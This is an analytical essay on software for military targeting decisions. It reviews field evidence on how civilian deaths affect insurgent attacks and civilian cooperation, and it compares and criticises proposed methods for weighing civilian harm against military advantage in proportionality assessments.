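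Forecasts are especially difficult to check when commanders act on them. If a model predicts that a strike will lead an ally to close an airfield, and the commander cancels the strike, nobody learns whether the ally would have closed it. Most strikes that go ahead will be ones for which the model predicted little political harm. Their outcomes can show whether the model misses harm, but not whether the harm it predicts would have occurred.

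Some smaller predictions would be easier to test. Before a strike, a staff could record the model's forecast of how many tips it will receive from the district in the following month, with and without civilian deaths. It could then compare the result with similar districts that had no strike, to see how much the number changes anyway. The staff could also score officers' and ambassadors' forecasts of the same events to see whether the model adds anything to the existing review.

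### Language models since 2024

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced that the American company Scale AI would lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI in military planning. Its partners included Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril, and the first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge was meant to combine language models with simulations and war games so that staffs could draft and compare courses of action faster. It is unclear from public descriptions whether it estimates how civilians or allied governments would react to a strike.

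*Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment* (Volkova, 2026) presents an AI system that uses "digital twin" agents to simulate individuals, communities and whole populations. The system is meant to predict how people respond to persuasion, and its design includes checking the simulated behaviour against the real world. The paper is about information operations, so even a successful check would not establish how the same people would react to a bombing.

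A language model could account for responses that no analyst had listed, such as the enemy filming the hospital. But its assumptions are harder to inspect. An analyst who disagrees with them can't find and change a single rule, as they could with Athena's rule on blame, and the model's explanation of a forecast may not reflect how it produced the forecast.

Back-tests are also less trustworthy with language models. If a model is asked to predict the political consequences of the 2017 Mosul strike, its training data may already describe them, so a correct answer could come from recall rather than prediction. Testers would need events from after the training data ends, which further reduces the already small number of cases. War-game experiments with language models avoid this problem by using invented crises, but these have no real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

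Neither the Pentagon nor Scale AI appears to have published a test of Thunderforge's political predictions. No public study seems to have measured how accurately any language model predicts the reaction of a population or an ally to particular strikes.

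## What field data show about the political effects of civilian harm

Experts chose the values that simulations such as Athena use for people's reactions to civilian deaths. Researchers have measured real reactions in past wars, using surveys, tips to soldiers and records of insurgent attacks. Most of this work concerns insurgencies, in which an army patrols areas where the fighters live among the population.

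Armies use more force where insurgents are strong, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If a district has many civilian deaths in March and many attacks in April, the deaths may have provoked the attacks, or the insurgents may have been strong there in both months. Researchers therefore look for places or weeks in which the amount of civilian harm differed for reasons unrelated to insurgent strength.

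### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame* (2012) relies on the argument that, after accounting for how violent a district already was, it was largely luck whether someone was standing in the path of a stray bullet. The data fit this fairly well. The number of insurgent attacks in a district correlated at 0.95 with the number a week earlier, while the correlation for civilians killed by Coalition forces was only 0.04.

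They studied 104 Iraqi districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. The deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports, and the 168,730 attacks came from military records. Their main calculation was, in simplified form:

change in attacks this week = b × (change in Coalition killings last week) + g × (change in insurgent killings last week) + other factors

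"Attacks" here means attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces per 100,000 residents. Insurgent killings include only civilians who died during such attacks. Using changes instead of totals removes lasting differences between districts, such as long-standing hostility to the Coalition. The estimates were 0.0027 for b and −0.0168 for g, so attacks rose slightly after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did.

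Condra and Shapiro also tried a second method. They grouped weeks in which districts had similar levels and trends of recent attacks, and compared weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths inside each group. This matching put b at 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.24. A typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so the two methods predict the following number of extra attacks in the next week:

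Matching: 0.16 × 2 × 2.77 = 0.9

Regression (the first method): 0.0027 × 2 × 2.77 = 0.015

Matching and regression both imply more attacks after incidents of civilian harm, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 60. Matching implies an extra attack after nearly every incident, while regression implies one for every 67 incidents. Condra and Shapiro point out that the methods use different samples. Anyone putting a number into a targeting program would still have to choose between the two estimates.

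In the matching analysis, the rise in attacks lasted two to five weeks. The fall after insurgent killings lasted one week and was too small to distinguish from zero. The article's figure for this fall is 3.6 attacks for a typical incident in a large district with a mixed population, but both methods' estimates give about 0.4, so the decimal point appears to be misplaced.

Next week's deaths did not help predict this week's attacks, as they would have if deaths and attacks had merely followed the same trend. Another test gave some evidence that the Coalition killed more civilians when it expected more attacks, but this evidence weakened after the researchers dropped 693 district-weeks that were hard to compare with others. The researchers had no measure of how aggressively each unit fought, such as the number of rounds it fired.

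The reaction was concentrated in the more urban districts. In the regression, there was a clear reaction against the Coalition only in mixed districts, where no ethnic or religious group made up more than 66 per cent of the population. With matching, the largest reaction was in Sunni districts. The abstract contradicts the article's own results by stating that mixed districts did not react against the Coalition. The overall direction of the reaction is therefore better supported than the differences between regions.

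### Tips to soldiers

An angry resident may take months to join an armed group and take part in an attack, but can stop giving tips at once. Condra and Shapiro think this explains why attacks rose within a week. Coalition forces generally raided a site once they had two independent sources, so one or two people keeping quiet could save a group of insurgents from capture.

The types of attack fit this explanation. Shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours may notice and report, became more common after Coalition killings. Rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, became less common. If insurgents were simply answering calls for revenge, they must have been holding back attacks before the deaths, which the researchers consider unlikely.

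Earlier researchers could not use the military's records of tips, which were still secret. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2016) used newly declassified records and found that tips to the Coalition fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. This is more direct evidence for the link between civilian deaths and cooperation that Athena's designers assumed.

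The later version of *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* covers thirteen provinces over sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008. Many Sunni groups had recently turned against the insurgents, so people may have been more willing to inform, or to stop informing, than earlier in the war. The records also do not show how many residents told insurgents about Coalition movements, and no comparable data on those tips seem to exist.

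### Attitudes in Afghanistan

Condra and Shapiro also studied Afghanistan, in a 2010 working paper with Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar. Condra and Shapiro later wrote that the Afghan insurgency was more rural than Iraq's, and that a shortage of fighters seemed to limit it more than the risk of informers did. Afghan civilians were also less willing or less able than Iraqis to punish insurgents for civilian deaths. A rule that fits Iraq may therefore fail in Afghanistan, even with the same foreign army.

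*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) measured attitudes instead of attacks, specifically how Afghans felt about the Taliban and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition. Because a direct question would have been dangerous to answer, the study used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described a policy, such as prison reform, and asked respondents how much they supported it. Respondents were randomly assigned to hear the policy alone, or to hear that ISAF or the Taliban supported it.

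In a hypothetical example, men harmed by ISAF rate the policy 3.4 out of 5 on average when they hear no endorsement, 2.8 when they hear that ISAF supports it and 3.6 when they hear that the Taliban does. The ISAF endorsement lowers the average by 0.6 and the Taliban endorsement raises it by 0.2, which indicates the group's support for each side. Each man hears only one version of a question, so nobody can infer that man's view of ISAF or the Taliban from his answer.

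According to *Support for Combattants* (2011), an earlier version of the study, local interviewers surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in January and February 2011. The villages were in five majority-Pashtun provinces, and the Taliban draws most of its support from Pashtuns. Of the men surveyed, 37 per cent reported that ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 per cent reported that the Taliban had.

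Civilian harm by ISAF was associated with lower support for ISAF and higher support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban was associated with only slightly lower support for the Taliban and almost no increase in support for ISAF. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) also report that attitudes expressed in the survey helped to predict later insurgent attacks.

The researchers randomised which question each man heard, but exposure to harm was not random. Villages that already favoured the Taliban may have seen more ISAF operations and therefore more harm. People who disliked ISAF may also have been readier to blame it. The researchers recorded factors such as how often people met foreign troops and which side controlled the district, but they could not measure what each man had thought before the harm.

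Afghans' reports of who had harmed them also differed sharply from the official record. ISAF's data attributed 89 per cent of the 2010 incidents that killed or wounded civilians to the Taliban, yet slightly more men in the survey reported harm by ISAF than by the Taliban. Part of the gap arose because the survey counted damaged property and ISAF's data did not. *Support for Combatants* also suggests that some Afghans blamed ISAF for Taliban roadside bombs, reasoning that the Taliban would not have planted them if ISAF had stayed away. A model that used only the official record of who killed whom would not account for that resentment.

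What the attacker does after harming civilians may also affect their political support. ISAF sometimes paid families, typically about $2,500. Lyall and colleagues found suggestive evidence that helping people ISAF had harmed reversed much, but not all, of the shift towards the Taliban. ISAF did not choose the recipients at random, so the families it approached may have been easier to win back. If the payments did work, a pre-strike forecast of political effects would need to account for whether anyone intends to compensate the victims.

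*Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, used declassified military records and found that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians. This seems to conflict with the survey, but the findings could both be true, because a villager can report a bomb-maker without liking ISAF, and a few informers can provide many tips while average opinion stays the same. The survey also covered only men in mostly small villages in Pashtun areas, where informing may have been especially risky.

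### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, the United States used a computer to grade the security of South Vietnamese hamlets during the Vietnam War, and air force planners used the grades when deciding where to bomb. The system is one of the few cases in which researchers have been able to study the later effects of a scoring algorithm that influenced bombing.

According to a description quoted in Lambert's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016), the system combined answers to 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy into one score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Planners saw only the rounded scores because the mainframe had too little capacity to save or print the exact ones.

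The system used a Bayesian algorithm, which starts with a probability for each grade and revises them after each answer. In a simplified example with invented figures, a hamlet is equally likely to be grade 2 or grade 3. The first answer is that insurgents collected no taxes there last month, which is true of 80 per cent of grade 3 hamlets and 40 per cent of grade 2 hamlets.

Probability of grade 3 = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

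The score is the average of the two grades weighted by their probabilities, (0.67 × 3) + (0.33 × 2) = 2.67, which rounds to 3. The second answer, that insurgents fired on the hamlet last month, is true of 30 per cent of grade 3 hamlets and 70 per cent of grade 2 hamlets. It lowers the probability of grade 3 to 0.46 and the score to 2.46, which rounds to 2.

Two hamlets could have almost the same answers to the 169 questions and score 2.49 and 2.51, but planners saw only the rounded grades, 2 and 3. They could not tell that these hamlets were nearly identical, or that another hamlet graded 2 had scored only 1.6. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were substantially more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

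### What the bombing did

Earlier work had suggested that the bombing was counterproductive. Condra and Shapiro summarise a 2011 article by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas as showing that the bombing reduced public cooperation with the government more than it reduced the insurgents' military strength. However, planners tended to bomb hamlets where security was poor, so any comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets has to separate the effects of the bombing from those of poor security.

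In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Dell and Querubin used the rounding of security scores to compare hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it. They had to recalculate the exact scores because the mainframe had not kept them. The two groups should have been about equally secure before the bombing, but planners bombed the lower group more.

Suppose, using invented figures, that planners bombed 30 per cent of the hamlets just below the threshold and 20 per cent of those just above it. Insurgent units are later active in 44 per cent of the lower group and 40 per cent of the upper group. A difference of 10 percentage points in bombing has produced a difference of 4 percentage points in insurgent activity.

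Effect of bombing = 4 / 10 = 0.4

In this example, bombing a hamlet raises the chance of an active insurgent unit there by 40 percentage points. The estimate applies to hamlets that planners bombed only because the score was rounded down. Comparing all bombed and unbombed hamlets would give a different figure, because it would include hamlets that planners bombed for other reasons.

Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced participation in noncommunist civic life. A planner who counted only the fighters killed would therefore have overestimated what the bombing achieved.

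The method works only if the rounding affected hamlets solely through bombing. If officials also used the grades to decide where to send soldiers or aid, the comparison would combine those effects with the effect of the bombs. The results also apply to hamlets near a threshold, and bombing might have worked differently in a hamlet that insurgents controlled completely. Bombs killed people, destroyed homes and drove families away, and the study measures the combined effect, so it cannot separate the reaction to civilian deaths from the rest.

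*Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* also compares hamlets on either side of a border between two military regions. Commanders in one region relied on overwhelming firepower, while those in the other put more effort into winning people's support. The firepower strategy "plausibly" led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the American and South Vietnamese governments. This evidence is weaker because the regions could have differed in other ways. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Dell and Querubin add that their estimates cannot show whether winning people's support would have served American aims better than staying out of the war.

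The grade described a hamlet's current condition, not how it would react to an attack. That could create a loop in which bombing strengthens the insurgents, the hamlet's next score falls, and the lower grade makes planners more likely to bomb it again. Even if each grade were accurate, using the grades to choose where to bomb would then make security worse. A modern program that ranked districts by recent insurgent attacks could have the same problem unless its designers also estimated how each strike would affect later attacks.

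### Shelling in Chechnya

Jason Lyall, who later led the Afghan survey, found the opposite pattern in Chechnya. In a 2009 article, he studied Russian artillery fire on villages, which was more or less random. Insurgent activity fell afterwards in the villages that Russian forces had shelled. Because the fire was more or less random, it is less likely that these villages already differed from the others.

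Attacks may have fallen because villagers were afraid, or because some had fled or died, rather than because they had come to support the Russians. Unlike the Afghan survey, a count of attacks cannot detect a change of opinion among people who never took part in an attack. Fighters might also have moved from a shelled village to one nearby, which would reduce attacks in the shelled village but not across the region.

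The armies in the studies also depended on civilians to different degrees. When residents stop talking, an army that finds insurgents mainly through tips loses more than one that shells whole villages and may get few tips anyway. Condra and Shapiro expect their Iraqi results to hold mainly where insurgents are militarily weak and survive by staying hidden. They think civilian deaths could have a very different effect where insurgents are instead short of fighters. Nobody has tested either explanation on the Chechen and Iraqi data together, so one of the studies may be wrong.

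The political effects of an attack may also depend on why people think it happened. Condra and Shapiro cite a 2010 study by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor on Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes and later suicide attacks. The study found that demolitions could have opposite effects in the same conflict, depending on whether people saw them as justified punishment. This suggests that the number of people harmed is not enough to predict whether later violence will rise or fall.

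A program trained only on how many attacks followed could rate such shelling as a success, so its designers would have to exclude unlawful options before it ranked the rest.

### What a model could use

For a foreign army that patrols among civilians and relies on their tips, the best starting assumption is that killing civilians will reduce cooperation and increase attacks. The Iraq studies support this most directly, and the evidence from Vietnam also supports it. The Chechen result is a reason to give the opposite outcome some probability.

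The Iraqi data also suggest that most of the local rise in attacks ends within about five weeks, though this does not rule out longer effects. A man who joins an armed group six months after a strike may fight in another district, and a method that compares consecutive weeks in the same place would not connect him with the strike. A model could let the loss of tips fade over several weeks and treat recruitment separately, with a much wider range of uncertainty.

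An assessment of political effects should also record whom residents blame, which may not be the side that fired. Planners could get some idea of this from surveys taken before a strike, if anyone can conduct them safely. Without surveys, they could estimate those effects under several assumptions about blame and show the commander how much the estimates differ.

None of these estimates fits the substation example well. They are based mostly on deaths, injuries and destroyed property, not power cuts. The men in the Afghan survey had less than 90 minutes of electricity a day on average, so even a question about blackouts would have revealed little about a town that depends on its grid. The enemy also holds the town, and the attacker may have no soldiers there to receive tips or be attacked. This also limits how far the Iraqi figures apply to air strikes in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. None of the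 studies measures how allied governments react.

Even in Iraq, the average effect would be a poor forecast for one strike. Condra and Shapiro's regression accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in weekly changes in attacks. The average effect can still be real, but nearly all of the variation has other causes.

Suppose a district normally has 10 attacks a week, which happen independently and at random, and a strike that kills two civilians adds 0.9 attacks the following week, the larger of the two estimates. Attacks would still fall from the week before the strike to the week after in about 38 per cent of cases, and a commander who saw such a fall could easily conclude that the deaths had done no political damage. It would take roughly 100 such strikes to distinguish the average rise clearly from chance.

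The average also combines very different incidents. One incident might kill two travellers whom nobody in the district knew, and another might kill a doctor and her son whose funeral half the town attends. The Iraqi data would record each as two civilians killed. An officer or ambassador who knows the town might be able to tell the incidents apart and adjust the forecast, but could not work out from the published averages how much to adjust it.

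## Ways to combine different harms in one assessment

For a single strike, a commander's staff could, if thorough, estimate the casualties from the blast, the deaths of patients in the resulting blackout and, with much less confidence, the information that angry residents would stop giving. The commander has to make one decision from all three. Researchers and officers have proposed formulas and software for combining the estimates, but some lawyers object that no formula can do this.

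### A weighted sum

Suppose there are two ways to silence the headquarters. Option A destroys the substation. Option B bombs the headquarters itself, which stands beside occupied flats. The staff score military advantage in points and count harm in expected deaths. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Military advantage | Direct harm | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Option B | 8 | 4 | 2 |

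A weighted sum subtracts the direct harm from the advantage, then subtracts the indirect harm multiplied by a weight, w:

Option A: 10 − 2 − 12w = 8 − 12w

Option B: 8 − 4 − 2w = 4 − 2w

The scores are equal when w = 0.4. Given the same intelligence, a staff that sets w at 0.3 would destroy the substation, and one that sets it at 0.5 would bomb the headquarters.

A weight (w) below 1 is hard to justify. On Gillard's reading of the law, only uncertainty could justify one, and the figure of 12 may already allow for uncertainty. It could, for instance, stand for a one-in-two chance of 24 deaths. Lowering w because of uncertainty would then discount those deaths twice.

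Direct harm also has a weight, 1, so one direct death cancels one point of advantage. If every death has the same weight u, the scores are 10 − 14u and 8 − 6u, and option B scores higher when u is above 0.25. The staff therefore have to decide how many points of advantage a life is worth, even though the formula shows a weight only for indirect harm.

Which option scores higher depends on the scale used for advantage. With w = 1, option A scores −4 and option B scores 2. Rating advantage out of 100 instead of 10 raises the advantages from 10 and 8 to 100 and 80, and the scores become 86 and 74. Option A now scores higher, although there is no new information about either strike. For the same reason, a score above zero does not show that an attack is proportionate.

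### Double counting and uncertain inputs

Dialysis needs both electricity and clean water, so one analyst may count a patient's death under lost power while another counts the same death under lost water. If three of option A's 12 deaths are duplicates of this kind, the true figure is 9. With w = 0.5, correcting the mistake raises option A's score from 2 to 3.5, which moves it above option B's score of 3.

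A formula can also count the same harm at two points in the causal chain, such as when it has one term for the hospital's lost output and another for the deaths that loss causes. Political effects can be counted twice too. If residents stop providing information, planners may lower the military advantage from 10 to 9 and then subtract another point for lost cooperation. Under the proportionality rule, that loss should count only as a reduction in military advantage.

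Uncertainty about the hospital matters more than either mistake. Suppose the staff think option A would kill between 4 and 30 patients. With w = 0.5, its score could be anywhere from 6 to −7, while option B's score stays at 3 if its estimates are right. A program that printed only the central scores, 2 and 3, would make the choice look close but settled. The program would be more useful if it told the commander that option A scores higher only if fewer than 10 patients die. An engineer who knows the hospital's fuel supply might be able to say whether that is likely.

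Some errors affect both options. If an old survey understates the number of patients by half, the actual indirect harm is 24 for option A and 4 for option B. Option B's lead grows from 1 point to 6, so this error would not change the choice.

### Four alternatives to a single score

| Design | What someone has to specify | Who would normally set it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each harm and a common scale | Designers, unless commanders insist on setting the weights | Small changes in weights or inputs reverse the ranking |
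| Separate thresholds | A limit for each kind of harm | Political leaders or senior commanders | Differences within the limits have no effect |
| Undominated options | The criteria for comparing options | Planning staff | Most options may survive |
| Rules | Conditions and what follows from them | Lawyers, engineers and military experts | Nobody has written a rule for the case at hand |
| Written list without a total | Headings and the evidence needed for each | Staff officers | Readers may overlook an entry or give a vivid one too much weight |

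Separate thresholds prevent a large military advantage from justifying unlimited harm, and senior officials can set them without understanding the software. But the choice of limits can decide the outcome. If the limits are 5 direct and 10 indirect deaths, only option B passes. If they are 3 and 15, only option A does, and if they are 3 and 10, neither does. Thresholds can also favour the deadlier plan. Limits of 5 and 10 allow a plan that would kill 5 people directly and 10 indirectly, but rule out one that would kill nobody directly and 11 people indirectly, even though the second plan would kill four fewer people.

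One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose option C has an advantage of 7, direct harm of 4 and indirect harm of 5. Option B dominates option C, so planners can discard C without deciding how much each type of harm matters. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the commander still has to choose between them.

This method becomes less useful as criteria are added. If ten options have independent random scores on each criterion, an average of about three will be undominated with two criteria and about eight with five. Adding separate lines for water, schools and allied opinion could leave a commander with nearly the whole list. Uncertainty can also make it wrong to discard an option. If option C might cause only one indirect death, the staff should keep it until they know more.

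A written list can include effects that nobody can count. A commander might read that two people will probably die near the substation, that about a dozen patients could die if the generator runs out of fuel, and that an ally's parliament votes next week on the use of an airfield. The list's quality depends on who writes it. One officer might write "some risk to patients", which nobody could check afterwards, where another would write "up to 30 deaths".

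### Designs that apply rules first

The best-known design for an autonomous weapon is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built as a prototype in 2009. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks. It first checks each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions and obligations. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the attack.

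If the proposal passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. It allows more harm when people have rated the military necessity higher. If it finds no acceptable combination, it blocks the attack.

Because of the order of these steps, a high military value cannot override a prohibition, the way it could in a weighted sum. But the hospital would be protected only if the rules or the damage estimate included its power supply. Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in simulated drone missions, including one in which the drone held its fire because the fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The simulations showed that the program followed its rules in the chosen scenes, but did not test its casualty forecasts against real strikes.

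Zurek, Kwik and van Engers proposed a related control structure in 2023. Their hypothetical device generates possible actions and tests them using rules based on the law of targeting. It checks whether the target is lawful, compares the expected civilian harm with the expected advantage, and looks for a less harmful way to achieve the aim. For the comparison, someone must first specify how much harm a given advantage can justify, and the treaty contains no such figure. The proposal identifies the quantities a program would need, but it is only a design and includes no record of decisions made in war.

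*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can reason with, for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. Its categories include the target system, the method of attack, the military advantage and kinds of civilian harm such as disrupted digital services. It also records links between military and civilian systems, which the standard casualty worksheet doesn't record for the substation.

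The software applies rules to these records, and the paper gives two:

1. If the target system's data quality is 0.5 or lower and the attack would cause collateral damage, mark the decision as carrying a collateral risk.
2. If the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe", require a way to reduce the harm.

In the paper's imaginary case, a state plans to use malware against an enemy decision-support system that shares computing infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. The target's data quality is 0.45, because the enemy has labelled its civilian and military data poorly, so the first rule applies. The probability of harm is 0.81 and the severity is "Severe", so the second rule applies too. The software then returns a suggested measure, such as delaying the malware until the civilian systems can be disconnected.

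An investigator could later see which values triggered the warning, which is harder with a weighted sum and harder still with a neural network. But the cutoff can produce odd results. If planners label two possible harms "Severe", an 80 per cent chance of 10 deaths triggers the second rule while a 74 per cent chance of 100 deaths does not. The rule as printed also applies only to the value "Severe", so a harm recorded as catastrophic would need its own rule.

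The two rules determine when to look for a safer method, but not whether the remaining harm is excessive. That fits the duty to take precautions quite well. Because Maathuis and Cools assigned the values in their example themselves, it can show that the rules work as written, but not that 0.75 is a sensible cutoff or that an attack with a score of 0.81 would usually cause the predicted harm.

### Fuzzy logic and the Canadian proposal

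Fuzzy logic is one way to soften such cutoffs. Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) used it in a model for cyber operations, described in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*. They designed the model after interviewing forty military commanders and studying past attacks such as Stuxnet.

In fuzzy logic, a value can belong partly to two categories. The model divides a target's vulnerability, measured from 0 to 1, into three overlapping categories. A vulnerability of 0.35 belongs to the first to a degree of 0.16 and to the second to a degree of 0.21, so the rules for both apply in part. The program combines the results into one number, which changes only slightly when vulnerability changes slightly. By contrast, moving a building just inside half the blast radius can quadruple its casualty estimate.

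The model has three layers. The first takes 11 inputs, such as the target's defences and its connections to civilian systems, and estimates the effects of the attack. The second sorts those effects into intended and unintended, and the third labels the attack disproportional or "not-disproportional". Under one rule, if a weakly defended target has a previously unknown flaw and no connection to the internet or to civilian systems, success is very likely and there are no effects on civilian systems.

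Some of the model's numbers have little meaning. For example, it places the purpose of an attack, such as manipulating data, on a scale from 0 to 1 with overlapping categories. Purposes have no natural order, so it makes little sense for a value of 0.26 to belong partly to one purpose and partly to the next.

*A Collateral Effects Estimate Process for the Canadian Armed Forces* (Bellemore, 2020), a student paper from the Canadian Forces College, recommends building on this work. In its example, planners want to disable an air-defence command post. Before a cyberattack, they would need to know whether the post's software or network also serves civilians, neutral countries or their own side.

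Bellemore's process would supplement the existing collateral damage estimate:

1. Intelligence and cyber staff map the target's structure, hardware, software and connections.
2. They estimate how far the effects could spread, how long they could last, and how severe and likely they are.
3. The targeting officer sets the military advantage against collateral damage and "military disadvantage".
4. After the attack, the staff monitor the same factors to see what happened.

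Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg's *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* (2018) is the source of this three-part division. Military disadvantage covers unintended effects that hurt the attacker's own side, its allies or neutral parties. For example, shutting down a server might end another unit's secret collection of data from it. Planners can record some harm to allies in this category, whereas most targeting formulas have no place for it. The category does not include a forecast of how an allied government or population would react.

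The 2020 model separates legal use from operational use. The legal use compares only collateral damage with military advantage, while the operational use also includes military disadvantage. This separation is sensible because damage to an ally's military network is a reason against an attack but is not civilian harm.

In Bellemore's numerical example, the military advantage is 0.52, the collateral damage is 0.48 and the score is about 0.52. Whoever has authority over the operation then decides whether that score counts as proportional. Comparing the two figures directly assumes that a unit of advantage equals a unit of harm, so this method has the same problem as the weighted sum, though it is harder to see.

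To evaluate the 2020 model, its developers met for one day in April 2019 with four military-technical experts, who considered two fictional operations, one against a drone and one against a cargo ship. Bellemore reports that the software's results matched theirs by 75 per cent in one case and completely in the other. With four people and two cases, one changed opinion could alter such a figure a great deal. The experts had also supplied data for the simulation, so the agreement is less surprising. Bellemore calls the process tested but also wants the Canadian forces to test it for their own use, and this evaluation is better grounds for more testing than for calling the process tested.

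### A table of verdicts and a model of trust

Maathuis, in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), replaces the weighing with a table. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and civilian objects are either damaged or not. Expert-based rules label each of the 54 possible combinations proportional or disproportional. For example, they label an attack with low injuries, medium deaths, damaged objects and low advantage as disproportional.

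Of the table's 54 combinations, 34 are proportional when it covers only physical harm, and 30 are proportional when injuries also include psychological harm. The program then draws combinations at random and tallies the verdicts. Statistical tests confirm that the two versions differ.

This result is weaker than it sounds because repeated sampling can only reproduce the difference already in the two tables, which comes from four cases where the experts' rules gave different verdicts. The result may still be useful for showing how much the treatment of psychological harm matters under one group's rules. Maathuis leaves calibration with historical data to later work. Because the program uses categories, it also cannot distinguish between two strikes with "high" deaths, even if one would kill ten times as many people as the other.

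*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates how a planner and an AI system might assess a strike together. In the hypothetical case, a cyberattack would shut down an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft could enter. The civilian harm includes fibre-optic outages, and the attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

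The simulation tracks six quantities, including the planner's trust in the AI and how much authority the AI has. The AI's authority, U, changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35. The rate is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority. Later, trust collapses and the AI loses authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour-long planning period, or about 26 minutes, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the commander should delay, replan or abandon the strike.

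The paper gives no formula for the proportionality score, but it explains that the military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority. When the planner trusts the AI less, the calculated advantage of the strike falls and even becomes negative. Yet disabling the air defences would help the aircraft just as much whether or not the planner trusted the AI. The law also has no test based on how long a score stays above zero. A plan may look disproportionate for most of the hour and then become acceptable when the staff find a safer method.

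The paper describes the fibre outages as exceeding legal thresholds, but the proportionality rule sets no threshold for lost internet service. Such a loss counts only through the deaths, injuries and damage it causes. The simulation treats the outages as part of the collateral damage without tracing their effects on patients or ships.

Maathuis and Cools regard the model as effective partly because it withdraws authority from the AI under uncertainty, as expected from doctrine. The last term of the equation is designed to produce that behaviour, so seeing the behaviour in the simulation is a check that the model was programmed as intended.

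### Why outcomes cannot settle the weights

None of these evaluations compared a model's forecasts with the results of real attacks. Such a comparison could test the inputs. For example, if a program predicted 12 patient deaths, investigators could in principle find out how many patients died.

They could not find out in the same way whether 12 deaths were excessive. That part of the model can be compared only with legal argument, court decisions or other people's judgements, and experts often disagree. Software that learns its own weights has the same problem. Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, combine fuzzy logic with neural networks, which learn from examples. Someone must first label those examples proportional or disproportional, so a network that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce the labellers' opinions.

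### The dispute over quantification

The legal scholar Woodcock thinks that software should not recommend verdicts on proportionality. A machine-learning system would compare a strike with patterns in past data, but the law requires judging each strike in its own circumstances. Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit. Valuing a life is partly a moral judgement, which Woodcock thinks needs a person who understands what death means. Woodcock has a narrower concern about software that only supplies information, which is that its errors and its selection of facts can shape the commander's reasoning.

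Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the military's reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War and argues that too much trust in computer models could displace judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. A casualty threshold can have the same effect without AI if officers come to treat every estimate below it as acceptable. Dorsey also wants commanders to take every feasible precaution before they ask whether the remaining harm is excessive, an order that a program reverses if it begins by searching for the highest score.

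These objections apply to some designs more than others. The objection about past data affects a neural network much more than a weighted sum, which uses estimates made for the strike in question. But a fixed weight treats every town alike, whatever the local circumstances. The lack of a common unit is a serious problem for a weighted sum and for a score such as 0.52, but it is no problem for methods that list the harms separately or discard an option that is worse in every respect.

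The usual reply is that people ignore harms that nobody quantifies, such as the hospital deaths missing from the American casualty worksheet. Dorsey calls this danger the McNamara fallacy, after the US defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War. People who commit it treat whatever they cannot measure as irrelevant. The danger is a reason both to distrust a total and to measure more. Dorsey's proposal that armed forces compare the harm they expected with the harm they later found would require at least some counting.

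Judgement without numbers has weaknesses too. One expert told Maathuis and colleagues that commanders estimate military advantage from "the feeling of knowing the opponent". Bellemore argues that numerical measures would make such assessments easier to reproduce and explain. A commander who refuses to state a weight still makes the trade-off. Choosing option B over option A implies a w above 0.4, if a direct death counts as one point. If the same commander accepts much more indirect harm for the same gain a week later, a lawyer can ask why. The commander may have a good reason, such as an enemy offensive due that night, so the weight implied by one strike is a poor rule for the next.

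The reply is too strong if it means that any number is better than none. An estimate of 12 patient deaths, with a range of 4 to 30, can look as reliable on a screen as a count of the people in a building. Adding the hospital estimate could also make the assessment seem complete when it still leaves out the closed school and the ally's reaction.

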